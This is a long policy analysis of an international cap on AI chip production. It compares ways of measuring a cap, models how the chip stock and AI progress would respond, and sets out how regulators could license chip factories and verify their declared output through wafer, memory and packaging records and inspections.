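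A newer processor can also do more with the same amount of memory. In Nvidia's results on the MLPerf benchmark, 72 of its Vera Rubin GPUs ran the DeepSeek R1 model at about 1.18 million tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). An earlier system of 288 GB300 GPUs reached 2.71 million. Every GPU in both systems has 288 GB of memory, but each Vera Rubin GPU produced about 75% more tokens a second. The systems differ in size and the comparison uses one model, so 75% is only a rough guide to the increase in output that a memory cap would miss.

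Chipmakers' strongest response to a memory cap would be to stop using HBM. Graphics memory is slower and Cerebras's on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so neither is a perfect substitute, but a tight enough cap could make both worth using.

### Counting computing power

Under a cap on FLOP/s, regulators would count each chip at its peak speed. Designers publish these speeds, and a laboratory can test samples. The cap would have to use peak speed because the speed owners actually get depends on their software and the task, which the manufacturer cannot know.

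Even peak speed is ambiguous unless the agreement specifies a number format. Tom's Hardware gives Jalapeño's speed as 3.4 quadrillion operations a second at 8 bits and 13.4 quadrillion at 4 bits. The H100 does about 2 quadrillion at 8 bits and is no faster at 4 bits, which its circuits do not support. Jalapeño therefore counts as 1.7 H100s in 8-bit operations, 6.8 in 4-bit operations, and 3.4 by its highest TPP, which is 53,600. A cap on 8-bit speed would encourage companies to devote more of each chip to 4-bit arithmetic, as they have already begun to do. Using the highest TPP would reduce that incentive, though 4-bit arithmetic may not be precise enough for training.

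Advertised speeds can also mislead. Tom's Hardware lists 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, about twice the speed implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the similar B200. The higher number probably assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. The agreement should specify speeds without sparsity. It should also use the highest clock speed a chip can sustain, because OpenAI plans to raise Jalapeño's clock speed from 1.70 to 1.80 GHz, which would increase its peak computing power by about 6% without any extra chips.

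### The same cap over three Nvidia generations

Suppose governments had set a cap that allowed one million A100s a year when that chip, launched in 2020, was Nvidia's leading one. They could have written the cap as one million chips, 23,000 wafers, 80 million GB of HBM or 320,000 H100-equivalents. All four versions would have allowed the same output at first. The table shows how much computing power each would have allowed if Nvidia had then used the whole allowance for H100s and later for B200s.

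| Unit of the cap | Limit | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1 million | 0.32 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Logic wafers | 23,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| HBM | 80 million GB | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| FLOP/s | 320,000 H100-equivalents | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

*Computing power allowed per year, in millions of H100-equivalents at 8 bits.*

The calculation assumes a 70% yield throughout and no losses in packaging. The A100's die is 826 mm², which gives 62 candidate dies per wafer. The B200 uses two dies, each the size of the H100's. The A100 and H100 each have 80 GB of memory, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 180 GB for the B200.

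Over two generations, a cap on the number of chips would have let yearly computing power grow almost eightfold. A wafer cap would have allowed about fourfold growth, because each B200 uses two dies instead of one. The memory cap would have been slightly tighter than the wafer cap, because the B200 has more than twice as much memory as its predecessor. Only the FLOP/s cap would have kept yearly computing power constant, by reducing output to about 128,000 B200s a year.

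This comparison assumes that yields and wafer sizes stay fixed, and it uses chips that Nvidia designed when there was no cap. A company under a wafer limit would have tried harder to improve performance per wafer, so the fourfold increase is more likely too low than too high.

### Why FLOP/s misjudges what a chip can do

The FLOP/s cap looks best in the table partly because the table measures FLOP/s, which doesn't capture gains from better memory. Nvidia's H200 uses the same die as the H100 and has the same peak FLOP/s, but its larger, faster memory lets it run the Llama 70B model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to the venture capital firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. A manufacturer could therefore switch all its H100 production to H200s without using any more of its FLOP/s allowance.

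In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) introduced a measure of inference, the work of running a trained model for users, that takes account of memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once. Each agent has a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones with each request, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

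A GB300 is worth eight H200s by this measure, but only about 2.5 by peak 8-bit speed, if its 8-bit speed matches the B200's. So if manufacturers switched from H200s to GB300s and kept total FLOP/s constant, the world would add roughly three times as much of this kind of capacity each year.

Memory explains part of the gap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves about 630 GB for the contexts of users' requests. Eight GB300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 1,800 GB. Doubling the memory nearly triples the space for contexts because the model's size stays the same.

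In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Li found that the total inference capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The iXBT report gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the inference figure. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the computing power.

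The gap may narrow, since Epoch AI models the next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, as a 2.2-fold increase per GPU. The index is also calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted output. If other chips fell short by the same proportion, their ranking would not change, but one check isn't enough to show that they do.

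The index also doesn't suit every task. Baseten notes that computing speed is the bottleneck when a model first processes a prompt and when it generates images or video. *Heterogeneous Computing* finds that the balance between computing and memory varies substantially even among AI agents, depending on what they do and which model they use. Operators can also run the same chip in different ways. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe the usual trade-off, in which processing more requests together raises total output but makes each user wait longer. Regulators would have to revise a legal limit based on one workload whenever typical use changed, and chipmakers would lobby over every revision. FLOP/s measures usefulness less accurately but leaves much less room for dispute.

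### Why a cap should combine several measures

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a compromise for the related problem of deciding when a computing cluster is large enough to trigger a pause. They prefer FLOP or FLOP/s as the main threshold and would use memory speed and interconnect speed only for secondary checks, because those speeds vary too much between systems to provide a clear trigger. The secondary checks matter more for a production cap, because manufacturers can redesign their chips around whichever number the law uses.

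The main limit could be on the total TPP of all covered chips made in a year, with a separate ceiling on the HBM that goes into them. A company that kept TPP constant and added memory, as Nvidia did with the H200, would reach the memory ceiling. One that avoided HBM would still use up its TPP allowance. The memory ceiling should give more weight to faster generations of HBM, because otherwise Jalapeño's memory and the GB300's would count equally. Wafer counts could be a cross-check, because TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers hold separate records that should agree.

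Regulators have already combined processing and memory limits in export policy. In January 2026 the US government allowed case-by-case review of some AI chip sales to China if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. However, that rule applies to individual chips and doesn't limit how many a company may make.

Separate ceilings are safer than one weighted score, which would be simpler but would let companies build chips with more of whatever the formula undervalued and less of whatever it overvalued. The ceilings need regular adjustment, though. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the computing speed of AI hardware doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. If chips followed that pattern again, two ceilings that fitted one generation would soon fit the next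 one badly. Companies would exhaust their TPP allowance first, and could use the leftover memory allowance to make each chip more useful than the cap's designers had intended.

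## Setting the ceiling and estimating what it would slow

A production cap limits how many chips the world adds each year, but developers use all the chips that have accumulated. Under many possible caps, the amount of computing power in use would therefore keep growing for years. A simple formula shows by how much:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S + Q

The installed stock of AI chips can keep growing for years after yearly output is capped. S is the installed stock, d is the share of it that owners retire each year, and Q is the capped yearly output. Suppose the stock starts at two years of output (S = 2Q) and owners retire a fifth of it each year (d = 0.2). After one year they have kept 1.6Q and added Q, for a total of 2.6Q. After two years they have 3.08Q. Growth slows because retirements rise with the stock, and it stops when retirements equal new output, at S = Q ÷ d, or 5Q. The stock takes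 about five years to double and ends up two and a half times its starting size.

A chip lasts 1 ÷ d years on average, so the eventual stock is the yearly output multiplied by that lifespan. The calculations below are in H100-equivalents and assume that the cap limits computing power, not the number of chips.

### How long chips last

Epoch AI thinks retirements have had little effect on the stock so far because sales have grown so fast. Under a cap, retirements would matter much more, but estimates of chip life differ widely. Space Daily reported that critics of the industry's accounting expect chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends a figure of four to six. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought GPUs in typical AI use survive one or two years, and three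 at most.

Some evidence suggests that chips last longer than three years. A Meta study cited by Space Daily found that 9% of chips failed per year. If that rate stayed constant as chips aged, they would last 11 years on average. Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Both companies have an interest in persuading investors that chips last, but their claims are hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

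Short estimates of chip life also partly reflect owners replacing working chips with better ones. Nvidia's chief executive has said that few buyers wanted the previous generation once Blackwell arrived. Under a cap, owners who couldn't get enough new chips would keep their old ones running longer. An average life of five to ten years (d between 0.1 and 0.2) is therefore a better guess under a cap than two or three years.

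### What different ceilings would allow

In the third quarter of 2026, the stock was about 40 million H100-equivalents, or only about one year of output at that quarter's rate. This leaves more room for growth than in the example above.

| Ceiling | Yearly output | Stock after 5 years if chips last 3 years | If they last 5 years | If they last 10 years | Eventual stock, 5-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
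| No new chips | 0 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 0 |
| Output of 2025 | 13.5 | 40 | 58 | 79 | 68 |
| Half of present output | 20 | 57 | 80 | 106 | 100 |
| Present output | 40 | 109 | 148 | 187 | 200 |
| Present output, then 10% growth a year | 40, rising to 59 | 142 | 184 | 228 | keeps growing |

*Millions of H100-equivalents, starting from a stock of 40 million.*

If chips last five years, a cap at half of present output still lets the stock double in five years. To keep the stock at 40 million, governments would have to limit output to 8 million a year, a fifth of the present rate, or to 4 million if chips last ten years. MIRI's formula of replacement plus modest expansion therefore implies a very deep cut in production.

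A cap at present output would still be a real constraint. Company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on their expansion, according to a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Without a cap, they would presumably buy whatever new factories could make. Assuming chips last five years, the stock would reach about 270 million in two years if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with 98 million under the cap.

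That comparison probably overstates the effect of a cap, because growth may slow anyway. Epoch AI estimates the rate was about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed once. It has also argued that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using the result, because the company first needs new data centres, then power plants and eventually new chip factories.

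### Baseline years, stockpiling and unfinished chips

"Present output" could mean output in 2025 (about 13.5 million H100-equivalents), in the four quarters to September 2026 (roughly 29 million if growth was steady), or at the latest quarterly rate (40 million a year). A cap at half of the latest rate would allow more chips than a cap at the full output of 2025, so the choice of baseline could matter more than the percentage.

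A short baseline would also distribute quotas arbitrarily among companies. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that AMD earned $0.8–1.3 billion from AI chips in the second quarter of 2025, when export controls and weak demand hurt its sales, and $1.7–2.4 billion in the third, after it launched a new generation of chips. A quota based on the second quarter would have been about half as large as one based on the third. A full-year baseline would smooth out such swings. The year should end before negotiations begin, or companies would raise production to get a larger quota.

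Companies would also try to stockpile before the cap took effect, as Chinese buyers reportedly did with memory in 2024. Factories already near capacity can't suddenly produce far more, but expansion already under way could add many chips to the stock during a long notice period. If output grew 2.5-fold during a year's notice, the stock would reach about 105 million by the end of the year, compared with 72 million if output had been capped at its present level from the start. An interim limit from the day of the announcement would prevent most of that difference.

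Chipmakers could also make logic dies and memory before a cap takes effect and package them afterward. A cap on finished packages would count these chips, but a cap on new wafers would not.

Unfinished chips create a similar problem. A chip takes about half a year to make, so production lines hold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the present rate. Exempting them would increase the present stock by up to half. Counting them against a cap set at half of present output would use up the entire first year's allowance, and factories could not start new AI chips for about six months. Governments could instead spread the unfinished chips over several years' allowances.

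Even finished chips don't go into use immediately. You et al. note a delay between the sale of AMD's chips and their installation, and think Amazon obtained the chips for its large Indiana data centre before all of them were running. The computing power in use would therefore keep rising for some months even if chip deliveries stopped.

### How much AI progress might slow

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model that gives some idea of what slower hardware growth would do. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the group expects a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *AI Futures Model* (2025) also discusses earlier models of this kind, including one that converted better algorithms into the equivalent of extra training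 computation.

An informal run from early 2026, on an unreleased version of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave these results:

| When growth in computing power stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It continues as projected | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the milestone by nine years, while stopping it in 2029 delays it by about one. By 2029 developers already have a much larger stock of chips, and in the model they are close enough to the milestone to reach it with those chips. Stopping in 2029 still slows the next stage about threefold.

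A simplified calculation shows where the nine years come from. The computing power that companies use for experiments is growing about threefold a year, and their human workforce about twofold. These rates are projected to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. Based on interviews and surveys, the model assumes that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research 2.5 times as productive. A hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles productivity, or perhaps triples it if research staff grow too.

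On these assumptions, experiments account for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If computing power stops growing, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal speed, averaging about half its normal speed over the first 12 years. Training runs also stop getting larger, which roughly halves overall progress again. Overall progress then runs at about a quarter of its normal speed, so the progress expected in the three years from 2027 to 2030 would take about 12 years.

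This simplified calculation leaves out AI systems taking over research work. The full model includes it, but limits the benefit of more coding labour to a 15-fold gain in research effort. Neither version includes AI speeding up the design of better hardware. A few months after publishing the model, Kokotajlo also moved the starting forecast, his median date for the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a cap that starts in 2027 would come late in the process and gain much less than nine years.

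The run also stops growth in the computing power used for research and training, which is closer to freezing the stock of chips than to capping output at its present level. Freezing the stock would take a ceiling of about 8 million H100-equivalents a year, and even then the leading companies could keep adding computing power by buying or renting chips from others. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. Nine years is therefore too high an estimate for a cap at present output, even if the model is otherwise right.

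Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different model, which makes progress depend even more heavily on hardware. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon depends on training computation (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A). Algorithms improve according to

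dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computation used for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. If computing power stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero.

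OpenAI's own projections show its spending growing more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the forecast delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after spending growth slows.

Their rule gives a rough estimate of how much a production cap would slow AI progress. If chips last five years, a cap at present output would let the stock grow 3.7-fold in five years. Without the cap, growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would increase that much in about 17 months. Five years under the cap would therefore bring about 17 months' worth of progress, as long as AI developers' share of the world's chips stayed the same and algorithmic progress slowed soon after chip growth did.

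The evidence for the rule is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. A shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon within these families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the models were trained. This supports the link between training computation and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that matters more for a cap, that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out rapid progress through software alone.

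### Better algorithms on existing chips

Algorithms could improve much faster than a capped stock of chips grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the improvement at about 3.5-fold a year, slightly above the threefold that Scher and colleagues cite. At the lower rate, five years of progress would make each chip 243 times as useful for reaching a given ability. The stock would grow 3.7-fold under a cap at present output and twofold under a cap at half that, which looks like a small difference by comparison.

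The value of a cap depends mostly on how much a chip shortage would slow algorithmic research. If the shortage halved the pace, the five-year gain from that research would be about 16-fold instead of 243-fold. Past rates of improvement don't show how large the slowdown would be, because researchers achieved them while their computing power was growing rapidly.

Some sceptics think that the chips already in use are enough for vastly superhuman AI. One estimate is that ending all production of CPUs and GPUs would make the wait for it only 1.3 to 3 times as long, adding no more than a few years. The best reply is that discovering a method takes far more computing power than using it. Researchers who already knew how to build superintelligence might eventually run it in one data centre, but finding the method could take many large experiments. A long delay is therefore plausible, unless small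 experiments are enough to find a route that needs much less computing power.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments wanting to control existing chips as well could find 98.5% of them, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the group's proposal for a US-China agreement. The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a substantial secret project.

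### What happens when the cap ends

A production cap could postpone progress and then release it all at once, but this risk is greater when only training pauses, the case Christiano described. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argued that computing will keep getting cheaper during a pause in AI development, so hardware could build up in a way that it doesn't for most technologies. Under a production cap, chips don't pile up unused, and developers can apply better algorithms as they find them.

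Suddenly lifting a cap set at present output could still cause a jump in production. If chip speed kept doubling about every 2.3 years, as in Epoch AI's older data, the same number of wafers would yield about 4.5 times as much computing power after five years. Lifting the cap then could raise production from 40 million to 180 million H100-equivalents a year and double the stock within a year, if factories had kept enough wafer, memory and packaging capacity. If they hadn't, they would need time to rebuild it. Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years and a new factory four to five.

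Governments could instead lift the cap in steps, as Knaan Harpaz suggests for a complete halt. Raising the ceiling by 20% in the first year would increase the stock by about 12%. Steps would matter more after a halt, because the stock would have shrunk to about 13 million after five years, and returning to today's output would nearly quadruple it within a year. But nobody could enforce the steps if a major chip-producing country left the agreement and the others followed.

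## Licensing chip factories and checking their declared output

To enforce a ceiling on world output, governments would have to give each chip factory its own limit and then check what it makes. Governments usually set such limits through licences. None has yet used a licence to limit how many AI chips a factory produces, so anyone drafting one has to draw the terms from published proposals, American export rules and arms control treaties.

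### The terms of a factory licence

Al Ramiah and colleagues want national regulators to issue the licences. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency as well, and would require member states to hold their chipmakers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. His agency would mainly oversee how people train and run AI, but the same division of work between national and international bodies suits factories. A national regulator can fine a company or close its plant, but it may be lenient with a company the country's economy depends on. The agreement should therefore fix minimum terms and give foreign inspectors access.

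A licence has to cover every building that can exchange wafers with the factory. An overhead track carries wafers between two plants of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, so they work as one clean room. If only one of them needed a licence, the company could do uncounted work in the other. The licence should also cover lines that make phone processors if their machines could make AI chips.

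For each covered chip, the factory would register the customer, the design, the computing power and the memory. The regulator can't rely on what the customer declares. SemiAnalysis reports that weak customer checks at TSMC let Huawei get thousands of advanced wafers by ordering through other Chinese design firms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors examine chip designs and then test a few randomly chosen chips against them. The test is meant to confirm that chips contain agreed security features, but it would also show whether a chip matches the one the factory registered.

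American exporters already have to do something similar. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test chips from every shipment against their published specifications, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters must also certify that shipments of a chip model to China and Macau don't exceed half the number shipped for American use. This limits the number of a particular AI chip, though it applies to exports rather than production and the exporter does the counting.

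The licence would then state how much computing power and HBM the factory's covered chips may contain in total each year. Quarterly limits would help, because a company could otherwise exceed its annual allowance before anyone checked. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. This would stop a company from changing an entry later, but the company could still enter false information.

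Penalties need to be large and credible. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for at least $30,000, so on those figures alone, a seller fined $20,000 per illegal chip could still make money. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also bar offenders from public contracts. Revoking a licence is the heaviest penalty, but a government would hesitate to use it on TSMC, because doing so would halt production of most of the world's AI chips. Deducting several chips from the next year's allowance for each one made over the limit is a more credible threat.

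Licences that expire every year let the regulator tighten the terms each year. The nearest real example concerns the South Korean memory makers' factories in China. The United States replaced their open-ended permission to import American chipmaking equipment with annual licences from the start of 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access With Annual Licenses* (2026). American officials indicated that the licences should let Samsung and SK Hynix maintain production but not expand it or make major technology upgrades. The licences don't limit output directly, but they show that a government can attach a "no expansion" condition to a particular site. The regulator should decide on new capacity before a company orders its machines, because refusing permission to use a factory is much harder once the company has spent billions of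 dollars on it.

### Following wafers through the factory

A fab already keeps most of the records that an inspector would need, because it can't run without them. Wafers travel in sealed carriers of up to 25, and factory software tracks each carrier from machine to machine. These records should satisfy a simple equation for any period:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still in production

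A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish them has about 30,000 in production at any time, in at least 1,200 carriers. An inspector who arrives unannounced can pick a few dozen carriers and check their location and contents against the records.

A factory that also makes phone chips could most easily hide AI chips by recording their wafers as something else. Masks, the patterned plates used in lithography, make this harder. Each chip design needs its own set, usually several dozen masks, and the factory records which ones it uses on each wafer. Inspectors can compare that record with the registered designs. They can also examine chips midway through production, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests for checking security features. An H100 die is about eight times the size of a typical phone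 processor, so the two are easy to tell apart on a half-finished wafer.

When the wafers are finished, test machines probe every die and record whether it works. Inspectors can calculate the yield from these results, but which dies count as working is partly a commercial decision. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so it can use dies with a few defects. A buyer willing to accept more defects would get more chips from the same wafers.

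### How many chips a false yield could hide

Suppose a factory makes H100s on 10,000 wafers, each with 63 candidate dies, for a total of 630,000. If 70% of them work, the factory has 441,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 65%, it declares only 409,500 and can hide the other 31,500. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the reported yield was false, since yields differ between designs and chipmakers keep them secret.

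A cap meant only to slow the growth of the world's chip stock could tolerate 31,500 chips, since they would add less than 0.1% to it. But linked together, those chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that MIRI's treaty would ban, in about nine hours at the efficiency MIRI assumes. And if every factory understated its yield by the same amount, the factories could together hide almost 3 million H100-equivalents a year at the production rate of the third quarter of 2026.

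Before the hidden dies can be used as AI chips, each needs five stacks of HBM and a place on a packaging wafer. Together they need 157,500 stacks and, if a packaging wafer holds 30 H100 packages, 1,050 extra wafers. The table compares these checks, assuming inspectors can account for packaging capacity to within 2% and HBM to within 1%.

| Record | Needed for the declared 409,500 chips | Needed for all 441,000 | Assumed uncertainty | Chips it could hide |
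|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 points of yield | 31,500 |
| Packaging wafers | 13,650 | 14,700 | 2% | about 8,200 |
| HBM stacks | 2,047,500 | 2,205,000 | 1% | about 4,100 |

Under these assumptions, counting memory cuts the possible hidden output by almost nine-tenths. To reach 1%, inspectors would have to know how much memory the packaging company held at the start and end of the period, and how many stacks it lost in faulty packages. They would also have to check how many stacks each product contains, by opening or X-raying a sample.

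These checks are strongest when different companies in different countries hold the records. If SK Hynix delivers memory from South Korea and TSMC packages it in Taiwan, both would have to lie to produce a false count. As long as memory and packaging are scarce, a large secret order would probably leave another customer short of supply. But in a country with its own memory, logic and packaging companies, the government could order them all to falsify their records, so inspectors there would have to rely more on physical counts.

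The factory could also store the hidden dies and package them after leaving the agreement. Neither the HBM count nor the packaging count would reveal this, so the licence should require factories to keep rejected dies until inspectors have seen them. If the 31,500 good dies are among the 220,500 failures the factory reports in this example, one reject in seven works, and testing 30 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the factory has removed them, the pile will be 31,500 dies short. Inspectors also need to see broken wafers, because recording 714 good wafers as broken would hide about the same number of chips.

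Inspectors could use server records to match the serial numbers of installed chips to the factory's list. The declared chips would fill about 51,000 eight-GPU servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which Bruna Avellar co-wrote for IAPS, recommends this kind of check in data centres to detect smuggling. The check can show that a declared chip has gone missing, but it won't find one that the factory never declared.

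People can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the IAPS report cites the allegations to illustrate how people can fake an inspection. A serial number on a label is weak evidence, so inspectors should switch on a random sample of chips and read their identifiers electronically.

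### Inspections and trade secrets

Chipmakers have good reasons to keep strangers out, since a visitor might learn how a machine is set up, what yield a rival's chip achieves, or what a customer plans to sell next year. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access to what they need to check compliance. In a fab, inspectors could count carriers and scan mask identifiers without seeing the machine settings, but they would still need yields and some design data. For designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

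Routine visits could be modelled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors tour a plant, agree on an inspection plan, examine the equipment and then go through the records. They inspect more often and more thoroughly where the chemicals are more dangerous. A chip inspectorate could similarly spend most of its time on lines that make covered chips and visit older factories less often. OPCW members can also demand an inspection at short notice if they suspect a violation.

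Surprise visits should work unusually well in chip factories because each wafer spends three months there. An inspector who came every two months would be in the building at least once during that time. The factory could move suspicious wafer carriers before a visit only if it knew when the inspector was coming.

Permanent monitoring would be safer. Scher and Thiergart propose inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees, and estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make the newest AI chips. That is few enough to keep a team at each one. The best-known precedent is the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh large vehicles that left and X-ray some of them.

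Chips are much easier to smuggle out of a factory than missiles. One person can lift a carrier with 25 wafers, which hold about 1,100 working H100 dies, so guards at a fab would have to search parcels and bags as well as lorries. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are also harder to monitor than missiles, since nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. Their draft treaty leaves the monitoring methods to an annex they haven't written.

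### Checking that a line has stopped

If a factory breaks its licence, or governments lower the ceiling, some production lines may have to close. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think other countries could verify the shutdown of a whole fab from satellite images and its electricity use, and they see no technological hurdle to this. Arms control offers some support for their view. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities to the OPCW, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

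This method works best for a fab that has closed for good. An owner who hopes to reopen will keep the clean room's air and temperature systems running to protect the machines, so the factory will still use a lot of power. Satellites are even less useful when one line stops and its neighbours continue. Inspectors would have to go inside and put tamper-evident seals on the lithography machines, like the numbered seals used on containers of nuclear material.

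Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could verify a halt in the production of new AI chips "with ease". That is true if the factories close, but not if they switch to phone processors. MIRI's draft would end monitoring once a factory had satisfactorily closed or changed its purpose. That would be too early for a factory that only changed its products, because the same machines could make AI chips again.

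### Searching for undeclared factories

Licences and inspections cover only the factories that inspectors know about. The simplest way to look for others is to track chipmaking machines. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker considers an agreement under which states would tell an international organisation where their AI chips and chipmaking machines are. If a registered machine disappeared, inspectors would have a reason to search for it.

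Wasil and colleagues point out that floor area and the number of lithography machines set an upper limit on what a factory can make. Suppose an EUV machine prints 150 wafers an hour and each wafer passes through it 15 times. The machine can complete ten wafers an hour, or 87,600 a year if it never stops. At 44 good dies per wafer, that is almost 3.9 million H100-sized dies. Real machines stop for repairs, so this limit is much too loose to catch a falsely declared yield. But it shows how much one missing machine could matter if its owner had everything else a fab needs.

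A register that counted only EUV machines would miss a lot of production. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's several hundred older DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which Huawei would package into AI accelerators. The register therefore has to include DUV machines, many of which also make chips unrelated to AI.

Intelligence agencies can look for the rest of the evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest satellite and thermal images, customs records, unusual payments and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would also track specialists in chip design and manufacturing, whose disappearance from public work could point to a secret project. Each clue can have an innocent explanation, but a secret fab would have to avoid leaving all of them. It would need a large building, a reliable power supply, rare machines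 and experienced staff. An undeclared line inside a factory that makes other chips is harder to find, because the factory already has all of these for a legitimate reason.

### How much of this is ready to use

Published estimates of feasibility are broadly optimistic, though they reflect their authors' judgment and not trials in chip factories.

| Task | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Closest use so far |
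|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting working fabs | high, under a year | medium | missile and chemical plants |
| Finding undeclared or new fabs | high, under a year | high | satellite monitoring of nuclear sites |
| Tracking or restricting equipment and materials | medium, 1–3 years | medium | export controls on chipmaking machines |
| Verifying that a fab has shut down | – | high | destroyed chemical weapons plants |

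Barnett and colleagues specifically mention using inspections to cap the number of chips, but they are less confident in inspections than Scher and Thiergart are. The ratings may differ because Barnett and colleagues use "medium" to mean that putting a method into practice would take significant effort, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will among the major powers. A regulator starting now should plan for the lower rating. Cameras, seals and wafer records exist, but nobody has yet checked them against memory and packaging records to enforce a production limit.

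People who propose production caps have also said little about how to inspect fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten list fab inspections in only three of the eight proposals they compare, and in neither of the two with production caps. One of those two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, does call for surprise audits, in which inspectors would compare a factory's reports with its production logs and customs papers, but it doesn't explain how an inspector would deal with an uncertain yield.

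Koopmanschap and Barten judge that today's concentrated industry makes it technically feasible to keep new AI chips under control. They propose tracking every chip from the factory, restricting transfers of chips, and controlling the factories and their equipment. They find that factory controls weaken as dangerous AI requires less computing power, because simpler factories would then suffice, and they recommend tracking chipmaking machines to strengthen these controls.

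They think chip tracking is much more robust, because inspectors follow each chip no matter how few someone needs. That is too optimistic if tracking relies on factory totals. Making 10,000 H100s takes about 227 wafers, which fit in ten carriers, and the wafers for 1,000 fit in one. The 4,100 chips that could escape the memory count in the example above are a minor loss if a violation takes 100,000 chips, but they are enough for four violations if each takes 1,000. To prevent this, inspectors would have to give every working die an identity at its first test and track it from then on.

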